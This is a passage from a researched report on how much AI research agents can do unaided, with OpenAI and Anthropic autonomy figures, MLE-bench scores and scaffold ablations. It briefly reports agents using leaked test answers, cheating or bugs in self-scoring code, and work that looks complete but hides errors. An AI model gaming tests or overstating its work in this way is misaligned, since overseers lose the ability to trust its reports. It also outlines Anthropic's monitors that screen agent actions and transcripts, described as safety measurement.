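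Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human ones without knowing which were which. The Russian news site iXBT reports the average scores out of 10 in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

| | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Support for the claims | 9.32 | 7.23 |
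| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The lead in rigour seems to contradict Africa and Nguyen, who gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality. The agents in the larger experiment had an advantage because they reviewed one another's papers by running the code as well as reading the text. But AI judges may also reward documenting every step and claiming no more than was measured, which these agents do best. The TabPFN paper's limitations section claimed no more than had been measured, but the paper's design was still poor. The small deficit in novelty fits the shadow evaluations better. The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people still had to work out which of the 936 studies mattered.

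*Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on 15 open problems, each a follow-up to a published paper and proposed by that paper's author. The author also sets the conditions for success, and an AI judge applies them. This approach still uses expert knowledge, but it can cover more questions because experts don't have to read every submission. However, it depends on the AI judge recognising good answers that the author did not foresee.

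A weakness in open-ended work could hold back AI development as a whole. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If half of the work were open-ended and agents did only the other half a hundred times faster, the whole would go about twice as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98). If only a tenth were open-ended, the whole would go about nine times faster.

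## Where do people still step in inside the AI laboratories?

People at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose most research directions and check the agents' work, and they often have to help with longer tasks. Both companies published figures on this in 2026, based on their staff's everyday use of agents in real research projects rather than on benchmark tasks.

OpenAI provides the more detailed figures, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own at least doubled between March and October.

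| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the table, because an intern can ask for help. But agents working alone failed to complete about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person between half a day and a day.

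### How OpenAI counted successes and interventions

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain.

In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The November percentages count only tasks that agents completed on their own. If agents complete 25 of 100 long tasks alone and another 35 with help, their success rate is 60% by the September measure and 25% by the November one. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay criticising forecasts of very fast AI progress,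 that OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports.

The September report does not say what counts as an intervention. A researcher might correct a false conclusion, supply a missing file or add a request. Correcting a conclusion would suggest poor judgement by the agent, but adding a request would reveal nothing about its ability. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, because a researcher watching an agent can save time by correcting an error that the agent would have found later. The figure therefore shows that people intervened in most of the long tasks that succeeded, but not how many of those tasks would have failed without them.

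### Does length or kind of task matter more?

OpenAI calls its agents' abilities "jagged" because their success varies so much between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from the same report, as reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of the broad categories may overlap with narrower ones.

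| Kind of work | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Agents' success rates vary almost as much with the length of a task as with the kind of work. The gap between the best and worst kinds of work is 54 points. The gap between the two task lengths in October was only 11 points, but it is wider when shorter tasks are included. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and success falls by 45 points between those tasks and ones that take about six hours.

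Success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than they would if agents failed at a constant rate, in which case doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so a constant failure rate would imply 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the measured rate was 35%. In March, the rate for the shorter tasks was 23%, which would imply 5% for the longer ones, but the measured rate was 13%. One explanation is that each length range includes both easy and hard kinds of work. Another is that researchers hand over a long task only when they are fairly confident that an agent can do it. Errors in the estimated human times would also make the decline look smaller, because some short tasks would be counted as long and some long tasks as short.

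The effects of a task's length and kind are still hard to separate. Monitoring tasks may be short and inference code may take many hours to write, so the two breakdowns may partly measure the same thing. But the difference in length would have to be very large to explain the whole 54-point gap. Going from 16 minutes to six hours is about four and a half doublings, so each doubling accounts for around 10 points. At that rate, writing inference code would have to take roughly 40 times as long as monitoring a run. The kind of work therefore probably matters in its own right, and on these figures it predicts failure at least as well as length does.

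The standard for success may also differ between kinds of work. An agent that monitors a healthy training run only has to report that nothing is wrong. Code that serves a model to users has to work with a large existing system, and its tests can expose faults that nobody would notice in a written summary. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how easily the classifier could detect failure.

### What researchers keep for themselves

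Agents succeed least often at building things, whereas in the shadow evaluations Opus 4.8 did the engineering well and failed in its research judgement. These results seem to conflict, but OpenAI's researchers rarely ask agents to make the decisions that need such judgement. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning still made up very little of the output in August, although all types of work had grown since January.

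That measure probably understates planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. Even so, it shows why the success rates can't be used to rank the four weaknesses, since an agent can't fail at choosing a research direction if a person has already chosen it.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement, experiment planning, software quality and the reliability of results. Work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before scaling it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

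These complaints fit the failures seen in outside tests. Agents on ResearchGym planned experiments badly, and coding agents often missed errors that produced no error message. However, the complaints do not show how often each problem occurs or how much fixing it would improve the research.

OpenAI also asked who had supplied the core ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had supplied the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

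For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. The agents that trained bad behaviour out of small models at Anthropic did not need a person to set their direction, but they had a fixed score and could test an idea in half an hour. At OpenAI, people may remember their own contributions better than an agent's, which would make the human share look larger than it was.

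OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a similar division of labour in March. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he says AI can do experiments over a weekend that once took him a week of coding, but he would not let it design a whole complex system. His view predates GPT-6 Astra. In the November report, one pre-training researcher still claimed to be better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention but, iXBT reports, was not at all sure this would last.

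### Useful agents that need supervision

Researchers value the agents highly despite these weaknesses. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than have a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

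If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. This estimate is rough because a smaller team also spends less time on coordination. The trade was also hypothetical, and someone who expects to keep both their colleagues and their agents can easily overstate how many colleagues they would give up to keep their agents.

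By October, agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at OpenAI's list prices. At the $150 an hour METR used for human work on the speedrun, that would pay for 16 hours of a person's time.

Running many agents at once can make human attention scarce. By mid-October, more than 10% of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. If each of 16 agents needed one 15-minute intervention, the researcher would spend four hours intervening. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a related problem at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code.

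A shortage of reviewers is partly due to the agents' inability to reliably find their own errors. If they could, people could check less of the work. But the company may also want a person to be accountable for the code, in which case people would keep reviewing it even if the agents made fewer mistakes.

Better agents also help with problems that researchers used to take to colleagues. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead. These declines are indirect evidence of better debugging, and they don't depend on a model's grading.

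### What it means for Claude to lead a task

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt while a person supervises (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). At AL3, or "collaborates", it does large parts of the task under close human direction.

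Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so apart from the 26% it led, Claude still did roughly two-thirds of the work under close direction. No area reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes as identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

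This percentage isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. The index can count Claude as leading a task even if its supervisor corrects it several times, whereas OpenAI's November figures exclude such help. It also classifies the company's work by how it is done, while OpenAI counts the outcomes of tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

The index may also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose agents need five corrections on a typical task in February and two in August, and a rater puts the boundary between AL3 and AL4 at three corrections. The typical task then moves from AL3 to AL4, even though a person still has to correct the work twice. The rise from under 1% to 26% is strong evidence that the way people use Claude changed, but it doesn't measure how much more capable Claude became.

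People at Anthropic also step in for safety reasons. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. One automatic monitor checks actions before agents carry them out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, so they might not catch a badly designed experiment.

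### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people about the strengths and limits of Claude Mythos Preview. Only one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. A model that does most of the coding could still fall short of this standard, because a replacement also has to do the parts of the job that agents do worst.

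The survey is too small to measure opinion precisely. Even if the 18 people were a random sample of the research staff, as many as about 27% of the staff could agree. One commenter took the blogger Zvi to be arguing, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, that the better question is whether the results rule out such a replacement, and that they don't. However, nearly everyone Anthropic asked still saw something missing.

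Anthropic's system card for the model also presents excerpts as examples of where the model falls short of the company's own research scientists and engineers. Because the company selected these examples, they can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

### In which direction the figures could be wrong

OpenAI had publicly promised a research intern by September and then used its own measurements to judge whether it had succeeded, which gives it a reason to report high figures. Both companies also argue that the public needs to know how quickly AI is taking over AI research, and high figures support that argument. Fear of regulation could lead them to report lower ones, since a company that reports rapid automation may face stronger demands to slow down.

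Using a model to grade agents' work can bias their success rates up or down. If the classifier relies on an agent's claim that it has finished, it will count some faulty work as success. It may also count a task as the agent's failure when the task was impossible or the agent's tools had an error. Naam raised OpenAI's figures to allow for this and found that his conclusions barely changed.

The September report probably overstates agents' success rates because it leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose agents succeed on half of 60 tasks with clear outcomes and a quarter of 40 tasks with unclear ones. The report would show a 50% success rate, but the true rate would be 40%. Open-ended research probably has more unclear outcomes than coding, so the report would leave out more of the kind of work that agents did badly on in the shadow evaluations.

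Anthropic's own models rated the work for its index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give another copy of itself too much credit. The index also relies on written records such as Slack messages. Agents leave a record of nearly everything they do, but researchers may settle a project's direction over lunch. Missing such conversations would make Claude's share look too large.

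Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They have little reason to give an agent work they expect it to fail at, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for all of the research. The effect on the trend is less clear. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn what agents are good at and choose more suitable tasks, which would exaggerate it.

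As an extreme example, suppose agents completed 80% of suitable tasks and 20% of unsuitable ones in both March and October. If suitable tasks grew from 5% to 43% of those handed over, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%. Better delegation could then account for the whole rise between those months. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the models also changed during that period.

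### Real work and benchmark scores

Naam compares the laboratories' records with forecasts based on benchmarks. By his figures, the agents' 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which has published similar data. An estimate from benchmark scores is nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure.

Part of the gap comes from how each source measures human time. METR's benchmark times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the system may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, they would be much shorter for the same task, which could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Naam attributes much of the remaining difference to benchmarks' use of verifiable tasks, which are tidier than real research.

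Agents that need this much help can still speed up research. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times as fast). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

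METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. If so, the work people still do has not yet cancelled out the gains from agents. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks (Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't check which parts of the work still depend most on people. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). These evaluators could grade a random sample of tasks themselves, which would remove the companies' control over the grading and show how often a task succeeded only because a person helped.

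## How much do scores rise when one weakness is repaired?

Repairing one weakness has sometimes doubled an agent's score and sometimes changed nothing. The best evidence comes from Kaggle contests, where researchers have changed one part of an agent at a time. In the most recent of these experiments, scoring the agent's drafts more reliably made the largest difference on long runs.

### Medals on MLE-bench

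*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for agents. In each competition, the agent gets the description and the data and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions. It can check that its file is valid but never sees its score on the test set. The grader compares that score with the human leaderboard and awards medals under Kaggle's rules.

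| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 1 per 500 teams |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, an agent must finish 200th or better to earn bronze and 14th or better to earn gold. The main score is the share of runs that earn any medal.

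The best agent in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests. It won a medal in 16.9% of runs, and GPT-4o in the same scaffold won one in 8.7%. Only 82.8% of o1-preview's runs and 54.9% of GPT-4o's produced a valid submission. If every run had produced one, and the extra submissions had won medals as often as the others, o1-preview would have won medals in 20.4% of runs (16.9 / 0.828) and GPT-4o in 15.8% (8.7 / 0.549). Better debugging would therefore have raised GPT-4o's score by about twice as many points as o1-preview's. Both estimates are probably too high, because the runs without a valid submission were more likely to be on hard contests.

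When Chan and colleagues counted a contest as won if any of eight attempts earned a medal, o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% to 34.1%. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every contest, eight attempts would have raised the score to 77% (1 − 0.831⁸). The actual figure is much lower because the agent won some contests often and others almost never, and repeated attempts don't help in contests beyond its ability.

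Extending GPT-4o's run from 24 to 100 hours raised its score from 8.7% to 11.8%, less than the rise to 17.0% from making six separate 24-hour attempts. But the six-attempt score relies on the grader to pick the best attempt, while the agent in the 100-hour run had to choose its own best solution. AIDE sometimes chose badly, and the number of medals occasionally fell as the run went on. Adding a second graphics processor made no clear difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use it.

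### Scores in 2026

Scores on the official leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository have risen since then. Among entries dated up to mid-February 2026, the highest score was 77.8%, by Disarray, which combines several models. However, the developers of Disarray and of the runner-up (62.7%) report that their agents used leaked test answers. The highest score without such a report was 61.3%, shared by two systems that use Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI lists at least four contests in which the files given to the agent reveal the answers, and plans to fix them in a new version of the benchmark.

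*ScienceFlow* (August 2026) won a medal in 54 of the 75 contests (72.0%). That figure counts a contest if any of three runs won a medal, so it is not comparable with the leaderboard's averages. The system seems to benefit more from extra time than GPT-4o did, since it had won medals in only 35 contests within the first four hours.

The newer systems differ from AIDE in their models, scaffolds and often hardware, so these scores don't show which weakness the systems repaired.

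### Choosing a draft and improving it

An agent on MLE-bench writes many drafts of a solution before submitting one. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separated two parts of this process. The search policy determines which draft the agent works on next. The operators are the steps that produce a new draft by writing one from scratch, debugging one that crashes, improving one that works or combining two.

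AIDE's search policy is greedy. It always continues from the draft with the best validation score, which the agent calculates on training data it has held back. Toledo and colleagues compared this policy with two others. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to a draft that looks weaker but has had little work. An evolutionary search keeps a group of drafts, changes or combines them, and replaces the worst.

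They ran the comparison on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest contests, mostly with the model DeepSeek-R1. With AIDE's operators, the choice of search policy made almost no difference. The researchers then kept the greedy policy and rewrote the operators, and the medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%. With the new operators, tree search did slightly better, at 47.7%. So the operators had been limiting the scores, and a better search policy may have started to help only once the operators improved.

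It is harder to say which of the four weaknesses this repaired. The new operators changed three things at once:

- They asked for simple solutions at first and more complex ones after several attempts.
- They showed the model only the earlier work relevant to the current step.
- They encouraged it to reason at greater length, which roughly doubled the text it produced.

The gain of 5.7 points could have come from better ideas, better use of memory or more careful code.

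Memory alone did not seem to matter in AIDE. When Toledo and colleagues removed its running summary of earlier designs and scores, the medal rate stayed nearly the same. On PaperBench, by contrast, removing the shared files from Chen and colleagues' system lowered its score by 6.4 points. An agent in AIDE has less to remember because the scaffold stores every draft and its score and selects which draft comes next.

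The largest gain in the study came from improving the software environment while leaving the agent's design unchanged, and it exceeded the gain from the new operators. AIDE with o1-preview had scored 35.2% on these contests in the original tests, and it scored 45.9% in the environment that Toledo and colleagues built, which was more reliable and had a faster processor. Counting the agent's own mistakes would not have identified the original environment as a weakness.

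### The medals the agents already had

Toledo and colleagues also measured how much the agents lost by submitting the wrong draft. Agents normally submit the draft with the best validation score. The researchers instead picked the draft with the best test score, which agents can't see in a real contest. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, or two to three more medals across 22 contests.

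This shows more directly than a count of failures how much misjudged results lower scores. The agent has already had the idea, written the code and trained the model. Only its choice of which finished draft to submit changes, so the whole gain comes from that choice.

The researchers then also let the agents see test scores throughout the run. This raised scores over the normal procedure by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 15 to 16.6 for the two greedy agents. For tree search and evolutionary search, choosing the final draft by test score had already produced the entire gain, so misleading validation scores hurt these two agents mainly at that final choice rather than during the search.

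The gain of 9 to 13 points is an upper limit on what better judgement could achieve, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck, as with the fastest of the 650 NanoGPT versions. Even an ideal selection method would miss some of these medals if it used only the validation data. A fixed rule in the scaffold also makes the final choice, so the loss reflects poor measurement more than poor reasoning by the model. Submitting the top three drafts by validation score and counting the best recovered about 10%, but this again relies on the grader to pick the final draft.

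Longer runs made the problem worse. Over 90 hours, validation scores kept climbing while the best agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then fell. Toledo and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, in which repeated selection favours drafts that suit the validation data but not new data.

### The same exam for every draft

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tested that explanation with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers suspected that the scores were unreliable. The earlier agents had split the data differently for each draft and graded themselves with their own code. A draft could get the top score because of an easy split or a bug that gave it a perfect score, and every later draft would then build on it.

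AIRA2 divides the data once. The agent trains on 80%, a separate program scores every draft on another 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. The agent sees its scores but not the answers used to compute them.

The researchers built the full system, which runs eight agents on eight graphics processors, and then removed one component at a time. They used 30 MLE-bench contests, most of medium difficulty, with three runs each. The table gives the average position on the human leaderboard, where 0 is last and 100 is first.

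| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Each draft or repair written in a single step | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Drafts never build on earlier ones | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One processor instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents score their own drafts | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Reliable scoring added 15.0 points after one day and 19.7 after three days, when it added more than any other component. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures of 13.0 and 18.4. Agents that scored their own drafts did not improve over the last two days, while the full system did.

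The results are also evidence against overfitting. If the agents had been fitting their work to the 10% that guided the search, choosing the final draft on the unseen 10% should have been clearly better, but it made hardly any difference. After a day, the full system was only about 4 points short of what it would have achieved by choosing the final draft on the test set. So most of the loss from misjudged results on these contests was avoidable. However, the repair also stopped bugs and cheating in the agents' own scoring code, and the study does not separate the effects of these from those of honest error.

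Better debugging helped mainly at the start. In the full system, an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again before handing in a draft. In the single-step version, it gets one try per step. The single-step version scored 5.5 points lower after three hours but only 2.3 points lower after three days, because the search eventually made up for the failed repairs. With standard errors of about 3.5 points on each score, the later difference could also be due to chance.

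Using eight processors instead of one brought a large gain, but much of it came from the eightfold increase in computing. When both versions had 24 processor hours, the eight-processor version scored 3.1 points higher than the single-processor one. Switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the full system's 24-hour score from 71.8 to 81.5.

In one run, an agent improved its score by correctly interpreting a poor result. The contest was to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, and the agent's score dropped when it gave its model an extra quantity to learn. A greedy search would have discarded the idea, but the agent saw in the log that the model was still improving when training ended, after only 15 minutes of an available nine hours. It trained a larger model for longer and reached bronze, and later drafts reached gold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues selected this example, so it does not show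 how often their agent interprets results this well.

### What one sentence of advice adds

Ideas are not among AIRA2's components, and nobody tested how removing or supplying them would change its scores. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026), a different benchmark, gives an estimate of how much a good idea raises scores. It has 29 machine learning tasks on which agents normally work for 24 hours. A simple baseline scores 0 and a strong reference solution usually scores 0.5.

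The researchers condensed what agents had learned in long runs into one sentence per task, and gave a model this hint at the start of a much shorter run of 200 turns. On 22 tasks, the hint raised the average score of Claude Opus 5 from 0.441 to 0.547, and that of Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, from 0.403 to 0.447. The full runs without a hint ended at 0.592 and 0.449. The hint therefore raised Opus 5's score by about 70% as much as the rest of its long run did, and Muse Spark's by nearly as much.

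Bespoke Labs' hint gives the agent an idea, and because the hint comes from completed experiments, the agent also learns which of many plausible approaches worked. An agent that could have listed the same approach among ten others would benefit just as much. The hint therefore makes up for both weak ideas and misjudged results, as do the pseudocode hints on the NanoGPT speedrun.

### The repairs side by side

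The table lists the main repairs from all the tests. Where researchers removed a component instead of adding one, "before" is the score without that component.

| Weakness relieved | Test and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting early: agent cannot stop, new instructions | PaperBench, o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Lost coherence: shared files | PaperBench, GLM-5 | 27.3% | 33.7% |
| Lost coherence: running summary | MLE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-R1 | about 40% | about 40% |
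| Weak ideas: pseudocode of the solution | NanoGPT speedrun, o3-mini | at most 20% | 40–43% |
| Weak ideas: description of the method | ResearchGym, GPT-5 | 39% | 53% |
| Weak ideas: a researcher's idea to start from | Safety training, Opus 4.8 | about equal | about equal |
| Weak ideas: one-sentence hint | AutoResearchExam, Opus 5 | 0.441 | 0.547 |
| Poor debugging: several tries per draft | MLE-bench-30, Gemini 3.0 Pro, 24 hours | 68.6 | 71.8 |
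| Poor debugging: different scaffold | CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% |
| Several at once: new operators | MLE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Misjudged results: choice by test score | MLE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-R1 | 40–48% | 9–13 points higher |
| Misjudged results: same exam for every draft | MLE-bench-30, Gemini 3.0 Pro, 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| Misjudged results: extended reasoning | Shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 | worse papers, ungraded | both rejected |
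| Too few attempts: best of eight | MLE-bench, o1-preview | 16.9% | 34.1% |
| Too little time: 100 hours, not 24 | MLE-bench, GPT-4o | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Slow experiments: tool for parallel runs | ResearchGym, GPT-5 | 39% | 13% |

The last row shows that a tool meant as a repair can do harm. Claude Fable 5's rewrite of the scaffold for the shadow evaluations has no row because the rewrite left the main problems in place.

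### Why the biggest gain is not the binding constraint

The largest gain in the table doesn't necessarily identify the binding constraint, because points on different tests aren't equivalent. A medal rate changes only when an agent crosses a threshold, so an agent that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile of a hard contest may gain nothing. On the 30 contests above, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher average position than CobraAgent (81.5 to 72.7), yet CobraAgent won medals more often (78.9% to 72.2%). *MLE-World* (2026) found the same kind of reversal between two of its own search methods, one of which led by 9.8 points in gold medals but trailed by 4.4 in average position.

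The repairs also differ in strength. Choosing by the test score fully repairs the agent's final choice, whereas a one-sentence hint only partly repairs its ideas. Fully repairing a minor weakness can therefore easily raise scores more than partly repairing a major one.

How much a repair helps also depends on what else already works. In the invented research project whose chance of success was 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, making the ideas perfect adds 9.7 percentage points. If the agent already reads every result correctly, the same repair adds 32.4 points, from 48.6% to 81%. Experiments that remove parts from a finished system, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did, therefore tend to show larger effects than experiments that add one part to a poor system.

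The gain from a repair also depends on the model and the date. In 2025, o1 gained a lot from a scaffold that made it keep working, but a year later the same change did almost nothing for Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-5. The large debugging gain on CORE-Bench came from replacing the whole scaffold, which affects memory and instructions as much as debugging.

### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would give the same model the same tasks and have a person supply one kind of help at a time. The tasks should include some with an automatic score and some without, because the binding constraint may differ between them. There would be five groups of runs:

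- **Ideas:** the person proposes what to try but does not see the results.
- **Debugging:** the person makes the code do what the agent intended, and changes nothing else.
- **Memory:** the person repeats rules, decisions and findings that are already in the log.
- **Judgement:** the person says what a result supports and how certain it is, but does not suggest what to do next.
- **Control:** the person interrupts as often as in the other groups, with messages that contain no help.

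The hardest part would be keeping the kinds of help separate. A person who says "this test was too small to show an effect" is judging a result, but an agent will probably take it as a suggestion to run a larger test. Independent readers could check which kind of help each message gives without knowing which group it came from, and the researchers could drop runs in which the help differed too much from the kind assigned.

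The experiment would also need many runs. If the control group succeeds 30% of the time and one kind of help raises this to 50%, each group would need about 90 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 450 runs across five groups. The main shadow evaluations cost roughly $1,200 each in model fees, so 450 similar runs would cost about $540,000, plus the cost of processors, helpers and expert graders.

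The researchers could let a run proceed until it goes wrong, copy it five times and give each copy a different kind of help. This branching would require fewer runs because the copies would share the same early luck. It would show which help rescues a failing project, but it could miss help that would have been most useful at the start, such as a better first idea.

A few further runs should combine two kinds of help. If good ideas raise scores little on their own but a lot when a person also reads the results, a laboratory that improved only its agents' ideas would wrongly conclude that ideas don't matter.
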